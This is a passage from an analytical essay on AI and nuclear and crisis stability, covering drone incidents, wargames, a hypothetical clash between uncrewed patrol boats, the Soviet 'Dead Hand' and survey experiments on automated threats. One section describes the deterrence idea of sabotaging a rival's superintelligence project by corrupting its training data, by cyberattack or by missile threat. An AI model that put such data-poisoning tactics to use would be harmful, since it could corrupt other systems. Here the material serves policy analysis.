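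*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why AI could make promises especially hard to believe. It considers a case in which the United States might get AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival and wants to reassure them beforehand. Governments usually keep promises partly to protect their reputation, but the gains from breaking a promise of restraint could be much larger than any damage to America's reputation. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary. The president who made the promise might also have left office, or might change their mind once the country had such AI.

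They think reassurance could work, because Beijing could not be sure that such AI was possible, that the United States would get it first or that Washington would use it in that way. Modest reassurance might therefore be enough to keep Beijing from attacking.

Leaders may also never expect a large shift. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. They add that a state might not be able to destroy its rival's AI programme. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in the Perry World House volume that China might be content to let the Americans go first and then copy them, which fits Beijing's focus on spreading AI through its economy. But powerful AI will get harder to dismiss as the technology improves, and copying helps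 only if the leader's advantage doesn't become permanent first.

Some evidence for the motive comes from games. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one in which players run governments and AI companies, and governments that think they are falling behind sometimes attack to stop the leader. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) cites a war game, apparently the same one, in which this happens regularly. So people who take transformative AI seriously find the reasoning natural. But players are told that such AI is coming, which real leaders may doubt, and they don't face the destruction that a wrong guess could cause in a real war.

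### Fearing for the second strike

Leaders who want nothing from a rival could still act early because they are afraid of being disarmed:

1. AI helps a rival find nuclear forces that used to be well hidden.
2. Leaders fear that a first strike could destroy most of those forces.
3. In a crisis they therefore prepare to use their weapons early, or delegate the decision to launch to local commanders or machines.
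4. These steps make a nuclear war more likely, even if nobody wants one.

Powell treats this as closely related to the previous problem. Suppose that in the same 100-point dispute, whichever side strikes first has a 60% chance of winning. After subtracting its losses from the war, each state can expect 55 points from attacking first. No division of 100 points gives both states 55, so any peaceful settlement leaves at least one of them tempted to attack.

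*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how AI could make nuclear forces easier to find. China and Russia carry some of their missiles on trucks that move and hide. Drones could watch an area for long periods, and software could combine their video with other intelligence fast enough to follow a truck almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages could detect a submarine on its way to the open ocean. Software could also find patterns in sonar data and predict where to search next.

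But finding a launcher is much easier than destroying it. The attacker has to send its location to a weapon, which has to arrive before the launcher moves away. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres during a missile's half-hour flight. The attacker would also have to track and hit all the launchers at about the same time, while the defender used decoys. If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the chance of destroying them all would be about 0.6%. On average five would survive, and each could destroy a city.

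Submarines are even harder to find. Small underwater drones have limited power and room for sensors, and radio barely works under water, so a drone that finds a submarine may struggle to report it. Chinese submarines have to pass through known straits to reach the open Pacific, but Horowitz thinks that even watching them would take so many sensors that the task would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

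Fearon adds in the Perry World House volume that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, so thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and no AI could reliably estimate the chance that they would. He therefore considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each government fears that the other is about to attack.

This answers the first step in the argument better than the second. An attacker needs to be almost certain that a strike will work, but a defender may panic over a much smaller chance that it will. Rendall and colleagues likewise note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

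### Confidence and China's growing arsenal

Horowitz mainly argues that a state's confidence in its second strike affects how it uses AI. If leaders are sure that enough of their weapons would survive an attack, they can wait for confirmation that an attack is real, and have little reason to trust an unreliable machine to save a few minutes. Leaders who doubt this may accept the danger of relying on one. He suggests this could explain why Russia has been more interested than the United States in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo. North Korea and Pakistan might be tempted for the same reason.

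The idea is plausible, but Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test it. Other motives also complicate it. Even if his missiles are safe, an authoritarian leader who distrusts his officers may like machines because they cannot disobey or join a coup. That could matter in China, where Xi Jinping has removed senior commanders, though party leaders are also wary of handing control to software.

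The US Department of War expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. American discussions often miss that, if Horowitz is right, this expansion should give Beijing less reason to launch early or automate, because a larger force is harder to destroy. If China had 300 launchers instead of 100, an attack with the same 95% success rate would leave an average of 15 launchers instead of five.

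How China deploys its nuclear weapons matters as much as how many it has. It has built hundreds of new missile silos, which satellites can find without AI. Because silos cannot move, their missiles may survive an attack only if China launches them before the incoming warheads arrive. The Department of War says China is working towards being able to do this. Beijing would then depend on early-warning systems and have only minutes to decide whether to launch, and faster software is most tempting under that pressure. China has said it will not let AI make key nuclear decisions, but an AI warning system could still influence the people who make them.

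A war over Taiwan could increase the nuclear danger even if neither side planned a nuclear strike. US forces would want to destroy the missile launchers threatening their ships and bases. Some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. American software might correctly identify a DF-26 launcher but not which kind of warhead it carried. Chinese commanders who lost several launchers in one afternoon might think the United States was attacking their nuclear forces. Better tracking would make this kind of inadvertent escalation more likely because US forces could hit more launchers.

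### Threatening sabotage to stop superintelligence

A crisis could also be over AI itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence if it could prevent this. They expect mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each side holds back because it knows the other could sabotage its project. The term is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist and suggesting how to keep it stable, not calling for attacks.

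Suppose Beijing learned that an American company had begun training a system that could rapidly improve itself. Beijing might first secretly corrupt the training data. If that failed, it could openly disable the data centre with a cyberattack, and as a last resort it could threaten to destroy the building with missiles. Washington could do the same to a Chinese project, and if both governments expected this, neither would have much reason to start one.

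Escalating sabotage of a rival's AI training looks like brinkmanship because each step raises the danger. But secret sabotage may not deter anyone, since engineers who find corrupted data may blame their own mistake. And once Washington has started training, Beijing has to make it stop, which is called compellence and is harder than deterring it from starting.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out what the arrangement would need. Both sides would have to know which activities were forbidden and be able to detect the other doing them. Each would also have to be able to sabotage the other's project, and the other would have to believe it was willing to. Security would have to keep out criminals and terrorists but still let rival governments in. It is hard to see how anyone would keep it at that level, especially since companies have their own reasons to improve it.

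Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see deterrence as promising, but warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which they call dangerously unstable. Beijing would lose the options that raise risk gradually, the gentle part of Schelling's slope. It would have to threaten an attack on American soil, and Washington might reasonably doubt that it would carry it out.

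Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But they note that Washington was prepared to risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very fast. This makes it hard to know in advance at what point a government would risk war. Kennedy's advisers could count missiles in photographs, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing.

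Other critics would rather remove the reasons to attack than rely on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Protecting the industry conflicts with MAIM, which works only if the projects stay vulnerable. Resilience seems safer because it still helps if deterrence fails, but it would do little to reassure a government that fears what a well-protected American project might produce.

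### Taiwan's chips as a prize and a restraint

A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI without attacking its territory might target Taiwan. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips but relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would therefore make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

Capturing TSMC's factories intact would probably not give China a working chip industry, because TSMC depends on foreign machines, materials and software, and on engineers who might flee or refuse to work. Beijing also claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed, so chips cannot be its main motive.

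Denying the chips to the United States is a more realistic aim. A blockade could stop shipments without damaging a factory, and Beijing could tighten or loosen it as the crisis developed. American AI companies would soon have trouble expanding, and Washington would be under pressure to settle. But Washington might decide that it had to break the blockade quickly to protect its AI lead. By the logic of *r\**, Taiwan's chips make the island worth more to Washington and so raise the risk Washington will accept.

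The same chips give China a reason to hold back, because much of its industry relies on Taiwanese electronics. US export controls weaken this restraint, since a country that cannot buy the best chips has less to lose if Taiwan's factories close. Allowing sales strengthens the restraint but also helps China catch up in AI. Washington has loosened the controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. TSMC's new factories in Arizona could make the United States less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan, but if Chinese leaders see that vulnerability as leverage, they might want to use it before the factories are ready.

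### When doubt makes leaders cautious

All three motives assume that leaders have fairly clear beliefs about what AI can do in a war. They may not, and their uncertainty could make them more careful. Fearon points out in the Perry World House volume that cyberattacks make it harder to trust one's own forces. If a system fails, its operators may not know whether they made a mistake or an enemy got in. When both sides have this problem, starting any complicated operation becomes riskier, which he thinks could be "a mild force for peace". His 1995 article adds that new weapons may make both total victory and total defeat more likely, which would make war less attractive to a government that cares most about survival.

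Military habits also encourage caution. Horowitz notes that armed forces usually test weapons thoroughly and want to keep control of them, especially nuclear ones, though he also warns that people can trust new software too much. China's armed forces have particular reason for doubt because they have not fought a major war since 1979, so a commander planning to cross the Taiwan Strait would be relying on largely untested people as well as untested software.

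Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, argues that states are most likely to miscalculate in the years before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals have, and that fast and visible progress would be safer. Her view is compatible with Fearon's, because a government can have a reason to wait if it is unsure of its own systems and still assume the worst about a rival's. The caution Fearon describes should therefore weaken the temptation to use a lead, since using one requires confidence in one's own weapons. It does less to calm leaders who fear losing their second-strike capability, because they can be unsure whether an American attack would work and still be afraid to wait and find out.

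Experience in war can also remove the doubt on only one side. The war with Iran probably made American commanders more confident in Maven, which would make Washington less cautious, although China would be a much harder test. Chinese planners saw the same campaign and may have concluded that American targeting is better than they thought, leaving Beijing more afraid.

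## Uncrewed systems and the cost of provocation

Governments can increasingly test or pressure a rival without endangering their own people. Analysts disagree about whether this makes crises more or less dangerous.

Pessimists think uncrewed craft make leaders too willing to provoke a rival. A leader who would hesitate to send a pilot over a defended island may send a drone, because the likely loss is one machine. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023) warned that armed drones may make leaders more willing to use force by giving the impression that it carries little risk. The rival may also be more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft.

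Optimists argue that destroying a drone leaves no deaths to avenge. A state can shoot one down to show that it objects seriously, and the drone's owner can protest, send another or do nothing. In their view, this adds several steps between a diplomatic complaint and killing someone, so a dispute can escalate considerably before leaders have to consider war.

Both could be right, since the pessimists are mostly talking about how often clashes happen and the optimists about how far each one goes.

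### What states did when they lost drones

On 15 December 2016, the American survey ship USNS Bowditch was about to pick up an underwater drone roughly 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese navy ship that had been following the Bowditch launched a small boat and took the drone, an unarmed glider that measured seawater. The Americans radioed to ask for it back, but the Chinese ship sailed away. Beijing said its sailors had been checking an unidentified object for the safety of shipping, and returned the drone five days later. The dispute would probably have been much worse if the Chinese sailors had seized a boat with two Americans in it.

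Iran's attack on a US drone came closer to starting a war. On 20 June 2019 Iranian forces shot down a US Navy RQ-4, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The World (2022) credits the lack of a crew with preventing a broader war, and President Trump said at the time that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". But Trump still approved air strikes on Iranian radars and missile sites. By his own account, he cancelled them ten minutes before they were due to begin, after hearing that about 150 people might die, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed drone. The United States launched a cyberattack instead.

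The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Turkey, which shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and a crewed Russian jet a month later. Russia publicly ignored the loss of the drone, but after losing the jet it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria (Lin-Greenberg 2022, *Wargame of Drones*).

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it, and one hit its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. Physically, the incident closely resembled the 2001 collision near Hainan, but this time no pilot died and no crew was held, and the dispute faded within weeks. Russia's defence minister gave the pilots awards. US officials told reporters that American drones began flying farther south after the incident.

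In all these cases, attacking a drone had few consequences for the attacker, and in the Black Sea it may have achieved its aim. European governments also seem more willing to shoot at drones than at crewed aircraft. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* points out that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory. When three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down.

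China has flown drones where its crewed aircraft generally do not go. In January 2026, a WZ-7 drone spent four minutes in the airspace over Pratas, according to Focus Taiwan's *PLA drone enters airspace over Taiwan-controlled Dongsha Island* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War thinks this may have been the first confirmed Chinese military violation of Taiwan's territorial airspace in decades. Taiwan's defence minister said in 2022 that such an intrusion, by an aircraft or a drone, would count as a "first strike". Nobody fired, but the drone was out of the garrison's range, so the episode does not show what Taiwan would do about a drone within range.

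The Japan Joint Staff announced two more presumed Chinese drones in the gap between Yonaguni and Taiwan on 12 November. Including those already described, there were at least eight reported flights in 23 days. Japan's air force had already sent up fighters 442 times from April to September 2026, up from 265 in the same months of 2025. Of the 442, 285 were in response to Chinese aircraft.

The Japan Joint Staff does not count crewed and uncrewed aircraft separately, so its totals don't show how much of the increase was due to drones. Of the 25 notable incidents it listed for those six months, only two involved a drone, and in both China also sent a Y-9, a crewed intelligence plane. This suggests that the drones were adding to crewed flights more than replacing them.

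Japan sends piloted fighters to intercept the drones, so these encounters also put lives at risk. A collision might kill a Japanese pilot, while China would lose only a drone. Japanese leaders would then face far more pressure to respond than Chinese leaders might have expected when they sent the drone.

### What players did in wargames

Real cases are few, and they differ in too many ways to show how much the absence of a crew mattered. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tried to isolate that effect in an experiment described in *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019). In autumn 2017 he randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played the planners at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the same event.

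In the scenario, Katunia, a fictional country, has a border dispute with an American ally. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, while the other three learned it was an MC-12, a small propeller plane, and that its crew of four had died.

| What teams recommended or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
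|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Sending forces to recover wreckage or bodies | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Worry that retaliation would escalate too far | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1-in-35 chance that the three teams that chose strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. Seven teams is a small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also put a similar scenario to 158 US military officers. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued. Officers seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious whether or not anyone dies.

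The teams that lost a drone joked about it, and one player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But most still worried about looking weak. One team wanted fighters to escort future drones and threatened force if Katunia fired again. Another planned a second reconnaissance flight to show resolve. These players did not see a lost drone as grounds for war, but their plans would have made the next encounter riskier.

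All the players responded as Americans, and the game did not include a response from Katunia. The Predator was also an ageing aircraft that cost about $4 million, and one player said Katunia was helping to retire it. A government with fewer drones, or one that had told its public that the airspace was its own, might react more strongly. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could also weaken restraint. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expected little retaliation, which is what the pessimists fear.

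RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports a game in which both sides could act and both had autonomous systems. It took place in a future where China dominated East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, gives the moves in order:

1. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. The carrier was so old-fashioned that this had little effect.
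2. Japan and the United States held exercises near the Senkakus with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down.
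5. Japan and the United States decided that China had gone too far and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew.
6. China fired missiles at the fleets near the Senkakus and caused casualties. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had speculated about a world where robots destroyed each other and nobody cared, but that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

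The sequence of moves suggests that the escalation was gradual, although RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation. China seems to have treated uncrewed targets as safe to attack, and the losses built up until people on the other side lost patience and killed a crew. No machine reacted too fast at that point. The single-destroyer blockade is better evidence against AI advice, since it confused the side it was supposed to impress.

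RAND also thought that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines were at risk, which was roughly how the United States and Japan played. It was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were at risk, which was closer to how China played. But the safer arrangement left the Americans and Japanese reacting to China's moves, and a commander who read only that result might copy China. This was one exploratory game, however, and different players could easily have reversed the result.

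Both sets of games are now old. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) adds cases of American and Israeli drone operations and again finds that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate. It offers two further reasons why escalation is less likely. Drones can collect intelligence that helps avert a bigger conflict, and a drone attack may insult its target less than an attack by a crewed aircraft. A publicity summary says the book proves "conclusively" that drones are less destabilising than people think, but that claim is too strong for a handful of games, surveys and cases. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that many questions remain open, including what happens when drones become more autonomous.

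RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, models two major powers in a confrontation over a third country, which is close to the situation over Taiwan. In the model, autonomous weapons make war somewhat more likely if they improve an attacker's chance of winning, reduce the economic cost of fighting or increase the political benefits. The political effect may be weak, because the dissertation also tested Russian public opinion and found that using robots had no significant effect on support for an intervention. These results don't contradict Lin-Greenberg's, because he studied how officers respond to a loss during a crisis, while the dissertation studied the decision to go to war. A leader could show restraint after losing drones and still find an invasion more attractive because robots would do some of the fighting.

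### How many small clashes equal one large one

Whether uncrewed craft reduce the total danger depends on how many extra clashes they cause. Suppose, for illustration, that a clash between crewed craft has a 20% chance of escalating into serious fighting and one between uncrewed craft has a 4% chance. If ten uncrewed clashes replace one crewed clash, the chance that at least one escalates is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, which is higher than the 20% chance from the single crewed clash.

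Five uncrewed clashes would carry a total risk of about 18% and six about 22%, so the uncrewed option becomes the more dangerous one at the sixth clash. If each uncrewed clash carried only a 2% risk, it would take twelve clashes to reach that point.

This assumes that each clash is independent of the last, which the RAND game makes doubtful. If the risk per clash starts at 4% and rises by one percentage point each time, the total risk passes 20% at the fourth clash. But governments might get used to losing drones, and the risk per clash would then fall over time. If the ten uncrewed clashes happen in addition to the crewed one, as the Japanese incidents suggest they might, the total risk is about 47%.

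The real percentages are unknown. Most drone flights do not lead to clashes, and none of the eight near Yonaguni did. But the calculation shows how Lin-Greenberg can be right that each incident is less likely to escalate, even if the pessimists are right that the total risk over a year is higher.

A lower risk per clash also makes uncrewed craft less useful for brinkmanship, because the rival has less to fear. Chinese gunners held their fire against the crewed American escorts off Quemoy in 1958. If the United States answered a future blockade of Taiwan with uncrewed escorts, Chinese forces could sink one and wait to see how Washington responded, though the merchant sailors behind it would still be in danger. A blockade enforced by uncrewed Chinese boats would have the same weakness, since Taiwan could sink several without killing anyone.

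RAND likewise found that crewed systems may be better for deterrence, but also that replacing them with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. These findings are hard to reconcile, though a large drone fleet might reassure an ally even though the rival is less afraid to attack it. Drones seem better suited to probing and gradual encroachment than to frightening a rival into giving way.

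### When software chooses the manoeuvre

In most of the incidents above, a person was steering the drone or at least supervising it. Even then, the two sides can disagree about what a drone is for. *Why does the PLA object to Japan's drone plans* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Tokyo describes the drones it plans to put on its southern islands as coastal defence, while Beijing sees an offensive purpose. If software chooses how the drone moves, the rival also has to work out whether anyone meant the movement as a message.

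If a pilot flies too close to another country's aircraft, that country can at least ask whether he was following orders or showing off. A close pass by an uncrewed aircraft is harder to interpret, because the decision may have come months earlier from an engineer who set the software's minimum distance. The other side cannot tell from radar whether leaders ordered the pass that morning, the software followed a standing rule, or it mistook one aircraft for another.

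In a hypothetical scenario some years from now, an American and a Chinese uncrewed patrol boat are near Sabina Shoal at night. The American boat has instructions to identify nearby vessels and obey the international rules for avoiding collisions. The Chinese boat has instructions to keep foreign vessels away from the shoal, where a crewed Chinese coast guard cutter is anchored. Each boat has a supervisor on land who is watching several other boats at the same time.

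1. **Contact.** The American boat detects the Chinese one and turns towards it to get a better camera image. The Chinese software registers a foreign vessel getting closer to the shoal. The American supervisor could order the boat to keep its distance, if she is looking at the right screen.
2. **Warning.** The Chinese boat broadcasts a recorded order to leave. The American boat sends the recording to its supervisor but has no way to answer by itself, and the Chinese software treats thirty seconds of silence as a refusal. Either supervisor could still clear this up by calling the other on the radio.
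3. **Block.** The Chinese boat approaches from the right and crosses in front. Under the collision rules, the American boat has to give way, and it turns right to pass behind. The shoal is also on the right, so a polite manoeuvre looks like an attempt to get around the block. A supervisor who understood this could tell the boat to stop instead.
4. **Jamming.** The Chinese software jams the American boat's radio link. The American supervisor can no longer do anything. The boat follows its instructions for a lost link and speeds home by the shortest route, which happens to pass the cutter. The Chinese supervisor could end the jamming, but the boat now seems to be attacking.
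5. **Fire.** The cutter's captain sees an uncrewed boat coming at 40 knots. He knows that Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with explosive boats. From two kilometres away it would reach him in a little over a minute and a half, and he has to decide whether to shoot.

If the Chinese commander shoots, the United States loses an uncrewed boat and probably protests. If he waits and the boat hits the cutter, Chinese sailors may die. No leader chose this confrontation, and every machine worked as its designers intended. The case is closest to inadvertent escalation, since nobody foresaw how the two sets of instructions would interact.

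The trouble is easiest to prevent at the second step, when a conversation could still settle it. By the fourth, one supervisor has lost contact and the other has a bad reason to keep going. Adding a person "on the loop" therefore helps only if that person has time, a working link and some idea of what the other boat is trying to do. Underwater, there may be no link from the start. The Atlantic Council notes that long-range uncrewed submarines are cheap and harder to trace to their owners than crewed ones, but have limited communications.

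The third step illustrates another of RAND's conclusions, that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm things down. Players in its game also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. That would be hard at sea, because a boat that needs permission to fire looks like one that doesn't. A country would have to tell its rival about the setting, and the rival would have to believe it.

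Software could also make encounters more predictable. Anger and bravado don't affect it, and it can keep the same distance from every foreign vessel, so the other side would learn what to expect after enough encounters. But an update could change an uncrewed boat's behaviour overnight. Its owner may also prefer to keep the software's rules secret, since a rival who knows that a boat always gives way can force it aside. Existing rules of the road are little help, because some require a lookout on board and others cover only crewed craft, as Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* explains.

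A fight between fully autonomous patrols is still some way off. Harvard's Belfer Center judged that the fully autonomous weapons envisioned for Taiwan's defence were at least five years from ready. It also thought Washington was unlikely to use them against a blockade, because of the risk of escalation and the difficulty of understanding how advanced AI models reach decisions. However, neither boat in this example fires a shot, so they could cause trouble without being autonomous weapons. Navigation software, a radio jammer and a nervous captain nearby would be enough.

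After a collision between uncrewed boats, their records might show which one turned and why, something Washington and Beijing never agreed on after their aircraft collided in 2001. But sharing the records would also show the rival how the software makes decisions, so both governments would probably keep them secret. Each would then be asking the other to take its word that its boat had malfunctioned. Accepting that explanation might give both a convenient way to end the dispute, unless someone had died.

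## Threats carried out by machines

Software can make a government's intentions harder to read in encounters between patrol boats, but a government could also use it to convince a rival that a threat will be carried out. A leader who threatens a nuclear strike still has to choose to launch it, and may well refuse. If a computer controls the launch, the rival can no longer count on that refusal.

In commitment by delegation, a leader makes a threat more believable by handing its execution to someone or something that will not reconsider. It is like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. This works only if the other driver sees it happen, has time to swerve and believes there is no spare wheel. A driver who does it out of sight gives up control without putting any pressure on the other, and if both drivers do it at the same moment, they crash.

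Leaders can already commit themselves to carrying out a threat in weaker ways, such as making it in public so that backing down would be embarrassing, putting their forces on high alert, or letting officers launch without asking. But in each case a person still has to act, and an officer may look at the situation and decide not to, whereas a program launches when its conditions are met unless its designers included a condition that stops it.

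### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The nearest thing to a real example is Perimeter, a Soviet system that many people call the Dead Hand. Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation. The researcher Pavel Podvig has reconstructed the procedure from memoirs, interviews and a few documents. As Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes it, a launch would have gone roughly like this:

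1. Radars and satellites report an attack. At this point the command system is physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. The top political and military leaders confer and send a "preliminary command". This unlocks the communication channels but launches nothing.
3. Command posts wait for proof, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders can then order a launch, or decide not to respond if, for example, a single missile looks like an accident.
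4. If a reserve command post detects explosions and has lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff, it can give the order itself.
5. Perimeter's command missiles take off and broadcast the order as they fly over the country. Surviving missiles in silos then launch without any action by their crews.

The main dispute is over whether a person or a machine acts at the fourth step. The American analyst Bruce Blair first made the system public, using information from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reports that Yarynich later clarified that people in a protected bunker make the final decision. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that other former Soviet officials said Moscow never put such a system into service.

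The best document is a 1985 memo in which Oleg Belyakov, a senior Soviet Communist Party official responsible for the arms industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reproduces the passage and compares it to Stanley Kubrick's film, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but fails to announce it in time. The complaint suggests that Soviet retaliation was not fully automatic in 1985, and Podvig concludes that it never was.

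The argument resumed in September 2026. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to show that Russia had greatly expanded one of the reserve command bunkers between 2018 and 2024. The purchases included more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the system, has written that it can now operate in an "automatic" mode as well as an "automated" one, which would mean nobody in the bunker has to approve the launch.

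In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) replies that Russia never switched the system off and that an automatic mode was already possible in the 1980s. He also doubts that the mode matters much if the officer in the bunker simply turns a key when a red light comes on. That is a fair point, but officers do not always follow procedure. Podvig recalls that when the Soviet missile command once sent a preliminary command by mistake, only one missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognised the error. Officers who might disobey make a false alarm less dangerous, but they also make it less certain that a threat will be carried out.

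Horowitz and his co-authors cite former Soviet officers who said that Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders. Moscow kept the system secret, which would make no sense if its purpose was to frighten Washington. Delegation of this kind can steady a crisis, because leaders have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning if retaliation would happen even after their deaths. Belyakov's proposal was much closer to throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, because the enemy would have known about it.

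The only recent attempt to use the Dead Hand's reputation was not very serious. In summer 2025, President Trump gave Russia ten days to end its war in Ukraine, and Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the system in reply. Trump then announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines, according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). Meduza's *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric* (2025) reports that the Kremlin said only Putin's position was definitive. Medvedev had no authority to switch the system on, so the episode is weak evidence of how Washington would respond to a serious announcement.

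### Testing automated threats on British politicians and voters

History offers no proper test, so the American political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) ran one with surveys. In *Delegating Destruction*, they asked British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

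In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that he has given the order, and in the second that the system is also on. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and how likely it was to launch one by mistake if NATO did not. They also said whether Britain should join an attack that crossed the line.

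The first study, in September 2023, split 800 members of the public between the two versions. The second, in February 2024, did the same with about 1,060 people but dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. This made the test harder, since a real system might include an override. The third study, in October 2024, involved 117 members of parliament (MPs), who each read both versions in random order.

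| Effect of automating the threat | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems more likely to carry out the threat | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Less support for crossing Putin's line | Yes | No significant effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental launch seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant effect |

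Automated threats were not consistently more effective than human ones. Both public samples found the automated threat more believable, but only the first was significantly less willing to defy it. In that study, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control, but between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. The public, unlike the MPs, also feared accidents more when a machine was in charge.

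The theory holds that automation makes people back down because they find the threat more believable, but the MPs backed down more without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and that some may have preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Another possibility is that the MPs thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters.

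Both explanations are plausible, but the effect may also be weaker than it looks. Nine percentage points is about ten of the 117 MPs. If automation made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. The MPs answered questions on three outcomes, and a common correction for testing several outcomes would require that chance to be below about 1.7%, so the result is borderline. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the research, reported the same shift as 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

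The earlier version also included a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under human control moved the MPs by 0.39 points, about twice as much as automation added. In the first public study, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit one. A leader who wanted to frighten Britain could apparently get most of the effect by making an explicit threat, without automating it.

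### The danger of leaving the machine on

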